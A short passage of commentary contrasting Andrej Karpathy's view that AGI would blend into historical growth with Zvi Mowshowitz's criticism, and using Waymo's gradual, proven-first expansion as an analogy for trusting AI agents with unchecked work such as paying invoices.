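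Karpathy expects a much more gradual change. In the same interview, he said even AGI would blend into the roughly 2% annual growth of the past 250 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this position is indefensible, and in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* he accuses Karpathy of partly denying the premise that the machines would be AGI.

Waymo's history gives some support to each side. Sceptics who extrapolated from its slow early pace missed its later growth, but Waymo grew only in places where it had already shown that its cars could operate without a human driver. The equivalent for AI agents would be a company that lets them complete a defined type of consequential work, such as paying invoices, without anyone checking each result, and publishes how often they make mistakes.
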